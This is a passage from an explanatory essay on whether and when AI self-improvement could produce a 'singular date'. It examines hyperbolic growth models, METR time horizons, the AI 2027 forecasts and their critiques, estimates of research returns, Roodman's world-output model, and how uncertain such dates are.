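To compare these possibilities, we can give fixed heights to the ceiling and the peak from the regularisation test. This gives three curves that start at 1 and closely follow the hyperbola 1/(1 − t), whose singular date is t = 1. Two of them obey

dA/dt = A²·(1 − A/K),

one with a ceiling K of 1,000 and the other with a ceiling of 1,000,000. The third rises to a peak of 100 and then declines:

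A(t) = 1/√((1 − t)² + 0.01²).

(This one starts at 0.99995, which is close enough.) The ceiling equation has an exact solution, which gives the date at which the curve reaches each level:

t = 1 − 1/A + (1/K)·log[(K − 1)·A/(K − A)].

| Time | Hyperbola | Ceiling of 1,000 | Ceiling of 1,000,000 | Peak of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.9 | 10.0 | 9.78 | 10.0 | 9.95 |
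| 0.99 | 100 | 69.8 | 100 | 70.7 |
| 1 | infinite | 184 | 87,200 | 100 |
| 1.1 | – | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 9.95 |

The three curves are within about 2 percent of one another at t = 0.9, but at t = 1.1 the highest is about 100,000 times the lowest. The 2 percent difference does little to show which curve is right, because a hyperbola with a singular date of 1.002 instead of 1 also passes through 9.78 at t = 0.9.

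The lower ceiling becomes noticeable only when little time is left. The curve with K = 1,000 falls 10 percent below the hyperbola when A is about 29, at t = 0.969. If the full wait until T* is 19 months, as in the example from Chan and colleagues, this happens about 18 days before T*. The peaked curve falls 10 percent below the hyperbola at A = 44. With a ceiling of a million, the gap reaches 10 percent only when A is nearly 10,800 and less than a ten-thousandth of the original wait remains.

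By t = 0.99, a forecaster could see that growth had fallen well behind the hyperbola, but the cause would still be hard to identify. The curve heading for a ceiling of 1,000 is then at 69.8, and the curve about to peak at 100 is at 70.7. Their slopes differ by about a fifth, so a good series of measurements could in principle separate them, but only in the last hundredth of the time before the date.

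We chose these curves to illustrate the point, and others would separate earlier. A ceiling of 20, for example, would already be obvious at t = 0.9. The data can therefore rule out ceilings near the levels capability has reached, but not ceilings far above them. Deciding how much weight to give each remaining curve is a statistical problem.

### What local measurements can establish

Ord concludes that, without strong assumptions about the form of f(A), local measurements can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion. The blow-up condition depends on f(A) at every level of A up to infinity, but data cover only a finite range. Beyond that range, fast growth may fade and slow growth may speed up, for instance if AI systems that have exhausted the easy software improvements become able to design much better chips. A measured growth exponent below 1 therefore does not exclude a singular date.

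He still thinks a measured exponent above 1 should count as some evidence for an explosion, and one below 1 as some evidence against it. He would also look at how the exponent changes as capability rises, and at how quickly and how far generation times can fall. He expects even this evidence to be of little use near the borderline, because small differences there completely change the long-run behaviour and measurements of AI capability are rough.

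The data can also be evidence against a particular curve. On a hyperbola, the reciprocal of the growth rate falls in a straight line to zero at T*. Ord gives the example of a capability that grows by 10, 20 and then 30 percent a month. The reciprocals are 10, 5 and 3.3, which do not lie on a straight line. A hyperbola through the first two would reach infinity by the third month. If the growth rate instead kept rising by 10 percentage points a month, capability would grow as e^(0.05t²), which is superexponential but finite at every date.

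A defender of the growth models can reply that Ord's conclusion sets too strict a standard, because scientists never extrapolate from data alone. They use a theory to narrow down the possible equations, then use data to choose among those that remain. Eth and Davidson reason this way. They find that AI software has probably been improving faster than research effort, measured by the number of human researchers, has been growing. They conclude that, in their model, the feedback loop would overcome diminishing returns and progress would accelerate. That conclusion assumes that a relation estimated from human research will still hold when AI systems do the work.

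If we can trust a restriction on the form of f, measurements can be very informative. Suppose we knew that A grows at speed A²·(1 − A/K) for some K. An exact measurement of the speed at A = 10 would then determine the ceiling K. A speed of 99 would mean K = 1,000, and we could predict the level of A after the singular date of the matching hyperbola.

If the restriction is wrong, the same accuracy is misleading. On the peaked curve, the speed at A = 10 is about 99.5. A forecaster who was sure that capability had a ceiling would infer that K is about 2,000 and predict that A would be about 2,000 at t = 1.1, when the true value would be 9.95.

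A similar choice of form arises in the debate over whether a shortage of computing power would prevent an explosion. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how easily research labour can replace computing power in AI research (the elasticity of substitution). They fitted two versions of a standard production function to the same data.

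The elasticity matters because automation would take the mix of labour and computing power far outside the range of past data. Suppose research output is 1 when both inputs are 1, with equal weight on each. If computing power stays at 1, output is the square root of labour, L, with an elasticity of 1, and 1/(0.5 + 0.5/L) with an elasticity of 0.5. Raising labour by half gives 1.22 in the first case and 1.20 in the second, a difference that would be hard to detect in noisy data. Raising it a thousandfold gives 31.6 and 2.0. In the second case, output cannot exceed 2 without more computing power, however much AI labour is added, so growth would have no singular date as long as β is positive.

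Today's record is less informative than any of these examples, since nobody has yet observed AI research without human researchers. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that AI systems completed 26 percent of its internal AI R&D work with only high-level supervision in August 2026, compared with 1 percent five months earlier. Li and colleagues cite OpenAI's count of 3.1 workdays of AI agents' running time per human workday. They warn that figures like OpenAI's measure activity, not effective research labour, r or ε. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, reports that observers disagree about whether the present use of AI tools is the first stage of the feedback loop that Good described or a change more like the move from paper to spreadsheets.

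Ord suggests measuring generation times, the quantity his theorem singles out. He proposes that governments might require the leading AI companies to report them, especially for pretraining and for the later stage in which models practise on tasks with checkable answers. These reports would show whether rounds are getting shorter and by how much, and they could reveal a floor that companies had already reached. But in the 26-week example, they would show an unbroken 10 percent reduction per round until ten weeks before the singular date.

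## When the infinity belongs to the measure of capability

An infinite value of A need not describe anything extraordinary, because the infinity may come from the choice of measure. Black holes provide an example. Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 equations for the space and time around a concentrated mass contain the term 1/(1 − R/r), where r is roughly the distance from the centre. The term becomes infinite at r = R, the event horizon, the boundary within which nothing can escape. Ord recounts that physicists took decades to establish that this infinity is an artefact of the coordinates. With better coordinates, everything stays finite at the horizon, but no change of coordinates removes the infinity at the centre. A falling body crosses the horizon in a finite time by its own clock.

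Physicists call the infinity at a black hole's horizon a coordinate singularity and the one at its centre an essential singularity. Ord applies the same distinction to AI. A measure of capability has a coordinate singularity if its infinity disappears when we measure the same facts in another way.

### Mean time between failures

Ord's example is the mean time between failures, a standard engineering measure of how long a system runs before it makes a mistake. This measure can go to infinity at T* while the percentage of correct answers only reaches 100.

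Suppose an AI system does a series of one-hour tasks and gets 10 percent of them wrong, and its error rate then falls linearly to zero at T*. The mean time between failures is one hour divided by the error rate.

| Time | Error rate | Correct answers | Mean time between failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 90% | 10 hours |
| 0.5 T* | 5% | 95% | 20 hours |
| 0.9 T* | 1% | 99% | 100 hours |
| 0.99 T* | 0.1% | 99.9% | 1,000 hours |
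| T* | 0 | 100% | infinite |

The last column is exactly the hyperbola that the growth equation gives for ε = 1. A forecaster who looked only at that column would find a singularity at T* and could not predict the system's state at that date. From the error rate, the same forecaster would predict that the system makes no mistakes at T*, which is a definite and quite ordinary state.

This prediction still depends on the error rate falling in a straight line to zero. Ord notes that many systems never quite reach 100 percent, and if the error rate levelled off at 0.1 percent an hour, the mean time between failures would stay at 1,000 hours. The line also has to end at T*, since an error rate cannot be negative. We can therefore use the error rate to predict the system's state at T*, but not whether it will go on making no mistakes afterwards or start making them again.

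### Which changes of measure remove the infinity

Ord calls two measures similar if each grows without bound whenever the other does. Similar measures have the same singular date. On the hyperbola A = 1/(1 − t), for example, log A is only about 14 when A reaches a million, but both become infinite at t = 1. Forecasters can therefore ask whether there is a T* without first settling whether A or log A is the better measure.

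Calling growth superexponential requires first settling on a measure of capability. Ord's example is the Elo rating in chess. An Elo rating is the logarithm of a player's strength, where the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds that one beats the other. Chess programs' Elo ratings have risen roughly linearly, which means their strength has grown roughly exponentially.

A score with an upper limit behaves differently from A. Let B = 1 − 1/A, which rises from 0 to 1 as A rises from 1 to infinity. On the hyperbola above, B equals t, so it rises at a constant rate and reaches 1 at the singular date.

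This change of measure works on any hyperbola, so it cannot show by itself that an infinity is harmless. The finite value must also describe a state that a real system could be in, as an error rate of zero does. In the model of Chan and colleagues, A is software quality. If software improves by needing less computing power for the same work, 1/A is proportional to the computing power needed, and it reaches zero at T*. An AI system that needs no computing power is as impossible as one with infinite efficiency, so the change of measure does not make this infinity harmless.

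Even a real infinity in efficiency might leave other abilities limited. Ord points out that much recent progress has come from training on tasks whose answers a computer can check. On tasks without such a check, performance might level off no matter how much computing power a system had, and the system could still be worse than people at some tasks after T*.

### METR's time horizon

The time horizon is a widely used measure of AI capability from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50 percent. It behaves somewhat like a mean time between failures.

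METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR calculates a model's time horizon. METR pays professionals to attempt more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. Where it lacks reliable times, it uses estimates. It then runs each AI model six times on every task, fits a logistic curve relating success rate to task length, and takes the length at which the curve crosses 50 percent as the horizon. A two-hour horizon therefore describes the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the model works on them. When models succeed at a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people.

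On a curve of this kind, the odds of success fall as a power of the task length. Suppose a model succeeds on 90 percent of one-minute tasks, which is odds of 9 to 1. On tasks that take people L minutes,

odds of success = 9 · L^(−b),

where b measures how quickly longer tasks defeat the model. The odds are even when L^b = 9, so the 50 percent horizon is 9^(1/b) minutes.

| b | Success on eight-hour tasks | 50 percent time horizon |
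|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 29% | 81 minutes |
| 0.25 | 66% | 109 hours |
| 0.1 | 83% | 6,600 years |
| 0 | 90% | infinite |

As b falls from 0.25 to 0.1, success on eight-hour tasks rises from 66 to 83 percent, while the horizon grows from 109 hours to 6,600 years. At b = 0 the horizon is infinite, although the model still fails one task in ten. The value of b can also fall below zero, in which case the model would do better on long tasks than on short ones and the horizon would remain infinite. A forecaster with good reason to extrapolate b could therefore also make predictions for the period after T*.

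By METR's definition, a model has an infinite 50 percent horizon if it succeeds at least half the time at every task length. Ord takes an infinite horizon to mean perfect reliability on the kinds of task in the benchmark. That would be right if models failed at a constant rate per hour of work, because even a tiny rate would push success below half on a long enough task. The horizon also depends heavily on the chosen percentage. In a case METR (2026) mentions, 2 percent of the tasks are broken, so a perfect model would score 98 percent and METR would estimate its 99 percent horizon as zero. The same model's 50 percent horizon would be infinite if it scored 98 percent at every length.

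An infinite horizon would also leave many abilities untested. Ord lists creativity, learning from few examples and learning continually on the job. METR found that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software tasks, and it puts the horizon of Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Sonnet for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. METR's tasks are also self-contained, whereas most human projects that last months require collaboration. So it is unclear whether a model with a three-year horizon could do a three-year job alone or would need the usual feedback from a manager.

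Ord also doubts that a longer horizon would itself drive an explosion. The horizon measures duration, not speed, so he thinks an increase is unlikely to shorten generation times rapidly.

### The AI 2027 curve

The best-known forecast with a singular date for the time horizon accompanied *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published in April 2025. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, estimated when an AI company would have a "superhuman coder", a system that can do any coding task its best engineer can do, but much faster and more cheaply. They started from an 80 percent horizon of 15 minutes and a doubling time of 4.5 months in March 2025. In one version of their model, each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before. The total time for infinitely many doublings is

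4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months,

ten times the first doubling, which puts the singular date in December 2028. In the growth equation, this curve has an ε of about 0.15. Lifland and Jurkovic then assumed that AI would speed up AI research, which brings the date forward.

Lifland gave this superexponential curve a weight of 45 percent and Jurkovic gave it 40 percent. Both gave most of the remaining weight to an exponential. Jurkovic's central estimate of the horizon required for a superhuman coder was 1.5 months, and Lifland's was ten years, so neither needed the horizon to become infinite. At 2,000 working hours a year, these horizons are about 10 and 16 doublings away from 15 minutes. Before accounting for any speed-up from AI, the superexponential curve reaches those horizons in 29 and 37 months, while an exponential with a constant doubling time takes 45 and 73 months.

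In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (June 2025), the pseudonymous computational physicist titotal pointed out that the model's singular date depends only on the first doubling time and the 10 percent reduction. With the same two numbers, a model that started with a horizon of one nanosecond would reach infinity on the same day.

Every hyperbola has this property, since the wait until T* depends only on ε and the current growth rate. AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* argues that if doublings get easier as the horizon rises, anyone who starts from a much shorter horizon should also assume a much longer doubling time. Under the model's 10 percent rule, a start at 15 nanoseconds would imply a first doubling of about 16 years and a singular date about 163 years away. This is a fair defence of the curve, but it also means that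 the forecast depends heavily on measuring the present doubling time correctly.

titotal also fitted two superexponential curves to METR's data, each with three adjustable parameters, and found a negligible difference in how well they fitted. One gave an infinite horizon by 2030 and the other a horizon of a few months. The AI Futures Project agreed that many curves fit the past. It rests its case mainly on conceptual arguments, including one from METR's original paper. An artificial general intelligence that can do everything expert humans can do, at a given success rate, has an infinite horizon by definition. If anyone ever builds one, the horizon must become infinite on some date.

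titotal finds infinite horizons unreasonable, because a human with an absurdly large number of years could accomplish a lot. The disagreement is partly about what a horizon measures. If it measures the intrinsic difficulty of tasks, there will presumably always be some task beyond a given system. The AI Futures Project measures it relative to humans, so a system only has to match what people can do at every length. Its success rate could rise with task length, or fall but level off above 80 percent, and in both cases the 80 percent horizon would be infinite. The forecasters consider these cases substantially more likely than a success rate that eventually drops below 80 percent, which would leave the horizon finite.

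On this argument, an infinite horizon is believable because it would be an ordinary result. The argument supports a date when the measure becomes infinite, but it gives no reason for each doubling to take 10 percent less time than the last. If b in the earlier example fell linearly to zero, the horizon would become infinite without following a hyperbola. It would grow at a rate proportional to H·(log H)², where H is the horizon in minutes. The AI Futures Project also thinks it conceivable, though unlikely, that growth stays close to exponential until shortly before the horizon becomes infinite.

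The forecasters also argue that long tasks draw on the same general skills, such as planning and correcting mistakes, so progress on them should come faster. Lifland's intuitions about the difficulty of successive doublings implied that each takes about 0.93 times as much progress as the last as tasks lengthen from hours to weeks, and about 0.7 times as much from weeks to years. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, a constant factor of 0.93 would put T* 64 months away, and a constant factor of 0.7 would put it 15 months away.

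titotal's critique did change the forecast. It exposed a programming error in how the model handled AI's contribution to research, and fixing that alone delayed the median date for a superhuman coder by about nine months. Together with other corrections, it moved Lifland's median in the time-horizon model from August 2027 to November 2029.

The forecasters replaced the model in December 2025. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) forecasts full automation of coding three to five years later than the old model did, mainly because it treats AI's contribution to research differently. It keeps the shrinking doublings, with a median factor of 0.92, but ties them to computing power and software efficiency instead of the calendar. Users can also choose an exponential. METR warns that changing the doubling factor alone can move the automation of coding from 2028 to 2050.

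### Hyperbolas fitted to AI data

Others have tried to find a singular date by fitting hyperbolas directly to data. After METR published its result for OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025, a post on the forum LessWrong, *Hyperbolic trend with upcoming singularity fits METR capabilities estimates*, fitted the time horizon with a constant divided by (T* − t)^q, where q corresponds to 1/ε.

| q | Fitted singular date |
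|---|---|
| 1 | 6 November 2025 |
| 2 | 6 May 2026 |
| 3 | 15 November 2026 |
| 4 | 29 May 2027 |
| 5 | 11 December 2027 |

The post reported that these curves fitted much better than an exponential, but the comparison was faulty. A reader, gjm, noticed that the author had fitted the hyperbolas to the horizons themselves and the exponential to their logarithms, which makes the exponential look worse at the recent, large values. When gjm fitted both in the same way, the exponential did better than the hyperbola with q = 2. The author confirmed this and added a correction at the top of the post.

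In the table, the fit kept improving as q rose. As q rises and T* recedes, a hyperbola of this form turns into an exponential, so the best-fitting curves were those closest to having no singular date. The author ruled out values of q above 3 because he expected T* to come within a few months of the date when the horizon reaches one month. He also noted that exponents of this kind are usually close to 1 in physical systems. He took the infinity to mean only that AI could do any cognitive task that a professional software engineer can do, which might still not include research breakthroughs.

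For models released between 2019 and March 2025, METR itself found that an exponential fitted much better than a hyperbola. That is evidence against a strongly curved hyperbola, but a hyperbola with a small ε looks almost the same as an exponential over a few years of data. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* tries several shapes, including one that levels off and one with a singularity, and concludes that the data give little reason to prefer one over another.

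Fitting several measures at once does not solve the problem. In a half-joking essay, *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday* (2026), Pedersen fitted hyperbolas to five series:

- scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge
- the amount of text a dollar buys from a model
- the intervals between major model releases
- the share of code written with GitHub's Copilot assistant
- the number of AI papers about "emergence", the unexpected appearance of new abilities in models

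He searched for the one singular date that best fitted all five series, and always got the latest date his search allowed. A hyperbola with a very distant T* is nearly a straight line, and straight lines fitted most of the data well. Only the count of papers on emergence fitted best at a particular finite date, which was in 2034. He concluded that human attention was accelerating while the machines improved steadily.

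His choice of measures partly determined that result in advance. An MMLU score and a share of code cannot exceed 100 percent, so no improvement in AI could send either to infinity. Pedersen also took the logarithm of the amount of text a dollar buys, which turns exponential growth into a straight line. The count of papers has no fixed maximum, but there could never be infinitely many papers. Pedersen acknowledges this and interprets T* as the point where the trend can no longer continue.

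### Where METR's measurements stop

METR's latest addition to its chart, in May 2026, was an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a 50 percent horizon of at least 16 hours. METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The uncertainty was already large below that level. METR had estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The suite had few tasks longer than two hours, and most of the longer ones had no human timings.

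These limits matter for any forecast of an infinite horizon. On the AI 2027 curve, before any speed-up from AI, the horizon needs six doublings to go from 15 minutes to 16 hours. They take 21 of the 45 months before the horizon becomes infinite, so a suite that stops at 16 hours could not track the curve for the remaining 24. An exponential with the same first doubling would reach 16 hours in 27 months, and uncertainty about the initial doubling time could easily hide that six-month difference. To tell an infinite horizon from a very long one, METR would need tasks that take people years, and it usually measures how long a task takes by paying people to do it.

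## How precisely the singular date can be known

A forecast for the period after T* needs a value for T*. The formula gives one only if ε is above 0, which under full automation means the returns ratio r is above 1. Published estimates of r range from below 1 to above 1.

### Whether there is a date at all

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimated r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. They compared how fast each field's software had improved with the number of papers published in the field, which they used as a measure of research effort. The central estimate is above 1 in all three fields and highest for language models, but the uncertainty is large, and the estimates as a whole fall on both sides of 1. Chan and colleagues based their example on this work. According to Dong Jing's report on their paper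 for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, they cite central estimates from about 1.2 to 1.9. Li and colleagues note that one of these has a 90 percent credible interval from 0.727 to 2.094.

Paper counts are a poor measure of research effort. For example, language models commonly use residual connections, an idea heavily inspired by work in computer vision, but a count of language papers omits that work. The data on software are no better, since they give only an average growth rate for a whole period.

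Ho and Whitfill therefore tried a second method, using figures from OpenAI for 2022 to 2025. If software improves at a steady rate, research effort must grow just fast enough to offset the increasing difficulty of finding ideas, and r is the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. Software efficiency grew at a continuous rate of about 1.1 a year, which means it tripled annually. Spending on computing power grew at 1.3 and staff at 0.85. With a weight of about two thirds on computing power and one third on staff, effort grew at about 1.15, so r is about 0.96, just below the threshold. This method is also biased, because it ignores researchers outside OpenAI, whose numbers and computing power have probably grown more slowly. Including them would lower the growth rate of effort and raise r.

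A larger correction applies to both methods. In an explosion driven by software alone, AI labour grows but the stock of chips does not. If each 1 percent of extra computing power adds two thirds of a percent to research effort, and each 1 percent of extra labour adds one third, Ho and Whitfill calculate that the number to compare with 1 is r/3. Even the upper end of the interval above, 2.094, then becomes 0.70. If labour and computing power are stronger complements than this, the feedback loop stalls whatever the value of r. Labour can readily replace computing power in one of Whitfill and Wu's two fits, but hardly at all in the other. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* quotes Epoch AI, the research group that published Ho and Whitfill's article, as knowing of no good estimate of how easily one can replace the other. It also works through a case of mild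 complementarity, in which an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress about thirtyfold but would not produce a singular date.

The estimates also depend on what counts as capability. Most models treat better software as a larger number of researchers, but Ho and Whitfill remark that infinitely many copies of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, would arguably change little. If greater intelligence helps research more than greater numbers do, r could be much higher. If research output is measured by intelligence instead of efficiency, it has plausibly grown more slowly, and r could be lower.

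Ho and Whitfill want experiments, such as giving groups of researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing how much each group discovers. But they doubt experiments would settle the matter, partly because testing whether an algorithm works at the largest scale takes enough computing power for a frontier training run.

### Feedback from the rest of the economy

Holding the number of chips constant is an assumption. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models several research sectors at once. Progress in one sector makes research in the others more productive, and higher economic output pays for more research. In this model, growth becomes explosive if these technological and economic feedback loops are together strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

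A made-up example with two sectors shows why a single sector's r can mislead. Suppose software A grows at a rate proportional to A^(−0.1)·B^(0.2), and hardware B at a rate proportional to B^(−0.1)·A^(0.2). If either stayed constant, the other's growth would slow. But if they start equal and stay equal, both grow at a rate proportional to A^(0.1), which gives ε = 0.1 and a singular date.

Davidson and colleagues ran a simple simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress. With software research fully automated and research in other sectors only 5 percent automated, the simulation reached a singularity within six years. This result holds despite bottlenecks if tasks are automated fast enough. So an r below 1 for software would not rule out a singular date, but the forecaster would then also have to estimate the strength of every link between sectors.

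### Thorstad's objection

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks the case for sustained explosive growth is weak. According to a summary of his *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* on the Effective Altruism Forum, one of his main reasons is that good ideas become harder to find. A billion inflation-adjusted dollars of drug research produced more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one in the 2000s. Thorstad argues that even a slight fall in research productivity becomes substantial when it compounds over many rounds of self-improvement.

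A commenter on the summary replied that progress can accelerate even if each doubling of intelligence is harder than the last, provided that the research output of AI systems grows faster than the difficulty. The growth equation already includes this comparison. With the values that Chan and colleagues use, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, each doubling of software quality makes ideas harder to find, so that keeping the same pace takes 65 percent more labour, but it also supplies 100 percent more. After ten doublings, keeping the original pace would require about 150 times the original labour, and about 1,000 times would be available. If r were 0.727 instead, keeping that pace would require nearly 14,000 times the original labour, and growth would slow.

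Compounding therefore favors whichever side is ahead, and evidence that ideas are getting harder to find does not by itself show which side that is. Eth and Davidson answer that they found software has probably been improving faster than research effort has grown. Thorstad's objection is stronger against the assumption that r stays constant. He objects that a well-known argument for the explosion draws a conclusion about a whole curve from a single point on it, which is close to Ord's point about local measurements.

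### From r to a date

Even if r stays above 1, the singular date depends heavily on how far above 1 it is, because the wait is inversely proportional to ε = β·(r − 1). The table uses β = 1.01 throughout and an initial growth rate that, if constant, would double software quality in 4.5 months.

| r | Wait until T* |
|---|---|
| 0.727 | no singular date |
| 1.01 | 54 years |
| 1.1 | 5.4 years |
| 1.2 | 2.7 years |
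| 1.386 | 16.7 months |
| 1.9 | 7.1 months |
| 2.094 | 5.9 months |

One published interval for r thus covers everything from an explosion in six months to none at all. Even an exact value of r would not determine T*, which also depends on β. Ho and Whitfill warn that the data cannot determine λ and β separately, and they only hope that the ratio, r, is more reliable. If r is 1.386 but λ is 1, then β is 0.72 and the wait rises from 16.7 to 23.3 months.

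To see how this uncertainty affects the date, Li and colleagues assume that r follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, matched to the interval from 0.727 to 2.094. The probability that r is above 1 is then 74 percent. If it is, the median wait is 17.3 months, and the middle 90 percent of waits runs from about five months to nearly 15 years. In that case, the wait has a 15 percent chance of exceeding five years and a 7 percent chance of exceeding ten.

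The average wait is infinite, even though an explosion is certain in every case averaged. For long waits, the probability of waiting more than t months is close to 8.67/t, so a wait ten times as long is only ten times less likely. Waits of 10 to 100 years add about 20 months to the average, waits of 100 to 1,000 years add another 20, and each further tenfold range adds the same amount. Li and colleagues prove that the average is infinite whenever the forecaster's probability density for ε is continuous and above zero at ε = 0. A forecaster who cannot rule out values of ε just above zero should therefore not give an expected date. The median is still meaningful and is not especially late.

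These figures depend on the chosen bell curve, and Li and colleagues say their calculation does not validate the curve or the interval behind it. The waits also begin at full automation, and nobody knows when that will happen.

### Roodman's model of world output

The commenter who answered Thorstad also pointed to a much longer record. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), David Roodman of Open Philanthropy fitted a growth model to estimates of the world's total economic output from 10,000 BCE to 2019. The series starts at 1.6 billion dollars a year, calculated as 4 million people times a subsistence income of 400 dollars each, and ends at 73.6 trillion.

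Roodman wanted a model that allowed for plagues, wars and lucky inventions. In informal notation, his accompanying technical paper, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), gives it as

growth rate of y = s·y^B + δ + random shocks,

where y is world output, s sets the strength of the feedback and δ stands for gains and losses that do not depend on the size of the economy. The exponent B has the same role as ε. Roodman estimates it at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, so doubling the economy makes the feedback term about 46 percent larger.

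Roodman then simulated alternative histories from the same starting point. Of the first 20, one explodes by 3000 BCE and some have still not exploded by 5000 CE. When the simulations start from the actual output of 2019, the median explosion year is 2047, with a 95 percent confidence range of 16 years either way. Roodman had hoped that randomness would make infinite output merely possible, but it remained nearly inevitable, with a probability of about 1 in 10^69 that output never explodes.

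This tiny probability depends heavily on the form of the equation. B is 11 standard errors above zero, so within the model, growth almost certainly reinforces itself strongly enough to explode. The confidence range has the same limitation, because it shows only how precisely the data determine the median date if the equation is right.

Roodman tested the equation by fitting it only to data before a given year and then simulating forward to that year. If the model were correct, the actual outcomes would fall evenly across the range of simulated ones, with no pattern from one date to the next. The figure for 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the simulations, and the next two, for 1870 and 1913, were also above the 90th. The four most recent figures, all since 1990, were unusually low. The model underestimated growth during the industrial revolution and has overestimated it in recent decades.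 Errors that persist for so long suggest that a margin of 16 years either way is too narrow.

Roodman does not dismiss the infinity outright, because he finds the same tendency in ordinary economic theory. Robert Solow's standard growth model avoids it by assuming that technology improves at a fixed rate, whatever happens to the economy. Roodman instead lets people invest in technology as they do in factories and education. In his illustration, an economy starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology and produces one unit of output. Each generation, every input grows by that generation's output. Each input goes from 1 to 2 to 6, and output goes from 1 to 4 to 36, because better technology multiplies what the other three inputs produce.

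Continuing the calculation by hand gives inputs of 1, 2, 6, 42, and so on, the same sequence as in Ord's example of yearly rounds, which never reaches infinity. Roodman accepts this, observing that real innovations take time to spread and that such lags prevent an infinite result, though output could still become extremely large.

When he added natural resources that economic activity uses up, growth still accelerated towards an explosion, but the boom exhausted the resources and output collapsed. He concludes that the infinity is best read as a sign of instability, and that world output "might someday spike or plunge or follow a complicated path in between". On this reading, 2047 is roughly when the present pattern may break, and the date cannot be used to predict which of these paths would follow.

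### Improvements that arrive at random

Roodman's simulations combine uncertainty about the parameters with randomness in history. Li and colleagues study only the randomness, by assuming that the forecaster knows every parameter of the AI feedback loop.

In their model, capability A stays constant until an improvement arrives and multiplies it by a fixed factor. The wait for each improvement is random, like the wait for a radioactive atom to decay, and its average length is proportional to 1/A^ε. With ε = 0.39 and improvements that each double capability, the average wait starts at 4.5 months and is multiplied by 0.763 after each improvement. The waits add up to 19.0 months on average, the same total that the series of doublings gave earlier, but the total varies between runs of the model.

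How much the singular date varies depends on the size of the improvements. Every row of the table starts with the same average growth in the logarithm of capability.

| Each improvement raises capability by | Mean wait until T* (months) | 5–95 percent range (months) | Chance of T* within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16.7 | 15.5–17.9 | practically zero |
| 10% | 17.0 | 13.4–21.0 | 0.7% |
| 100% | 19.0 | 9.7–31.9 | 14% |
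| 900% | 25.2 | 6.9–57.0 | 20% |

The singular date is nearly fixed if progress consists of hundreds of small steps, because long and short waits cancel out. With only a few large steps, a single long wait can delay the date. If each step doubles capability, the first wait accounts for about 42 percent of the variance in the date.

Li and colleagues also prove that, for a given mean step size and current rate of improvement, the date is most predictable when all steps are the same size. One natural distribution of varying step sizes, with the same mean as the doubling case, raises the standard deviation of the date from 37 to 49 percent of the mean wait.

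No one has measured which row of this table applies to AI. Li and colleagues treat the size of an improvement as a free parameter with no direct empirical counterpart, and they call their dates illustrations, not forecasts. They also assume the power law. In their main model, ε is constant, no improvement makes things worse, and computing power and data play no part. The spread in the table remains even under these assumptions, and a fixed delay in deployment would remove the singular date altogether.

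### Uncertainty that does not shrink on approach

As T* gets closer, the forecast becomes more accurate in calendar time but not relative to the time remaining. After each improvement, the process is a copy of the original with every average wait shortened by the same factor. The distribution of possible remaining times therefore shrinks by that factor but keeps its shape.

With steps that double capability, the time remaining is on average 4.2 times the current expected doubling time, with a 5–95 percent range of 2.1 to 7.1 times. When the expected doubling time is 4.5 months, this gives the range of 9.7 to 31.9 months in the table. When it has fallen to a week, the range is about two to seven weeks. No forecast based on what has happened so far can do better on average, because the uncertainty comes from waits that have not yet ended. With 1 percent steps, the relative uncertainty also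 does not shrink as the date approaches, but the standard deviation is only about 4 percent of the remaining time.

This is a problem for anyone who needs time to prepare. Suppose a response takes twelve months and must have a 95 percent chance of being ready before T*. Li and colleagues calculate that, if each step doubles capability, the response must start while the expected doubling time is still at least 5.6 months. In the example from Chan and colleagues, the first doubling takes 4.5 months, so the response would have to start before full automation.

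Uncertainty about when full automation happens may affect the singular date more than uncertainty about the wait between the two. With doubling-sized steps, that wait has a standard deviation of about 7 months. If the date of full automation had an independent standard deviation of 24 months, the standard deviation of the singular date would be √(24² + 7²) = 25 months. Removing all randomness from the feedback loop would reduce it by only one month.

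### Telling acceleration from steady growth

Chan and colleagues want governments to be able to detect the onset of an explosion. Li and colleagues ask how soon an observer could do so under very favourable conditions. The observer sees every improvement as it arrives, knows the initial rate, and must decide between two hypotheses: that improvements keep arriving at that rate, so growth is exponential, or that the rate rises by a known factor after each one. The observer decides once, after a fixed number of improvements, and must have at most a 5 percent chance of error whichever hypothesis is true.

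| Each improvement raises capability by | Improvements needed | Mean time until the decision (months) | Mean time left (months) | 5–95 percent range of time left (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 130 | 6.6 | 10.1 | 9.4–10.8 |
| 10% | 30 | 11.4 | 5.6 | 4.4–6.9 |
| 100% | 9 | 17.3 | 1.7 | 0.9–2.8 |
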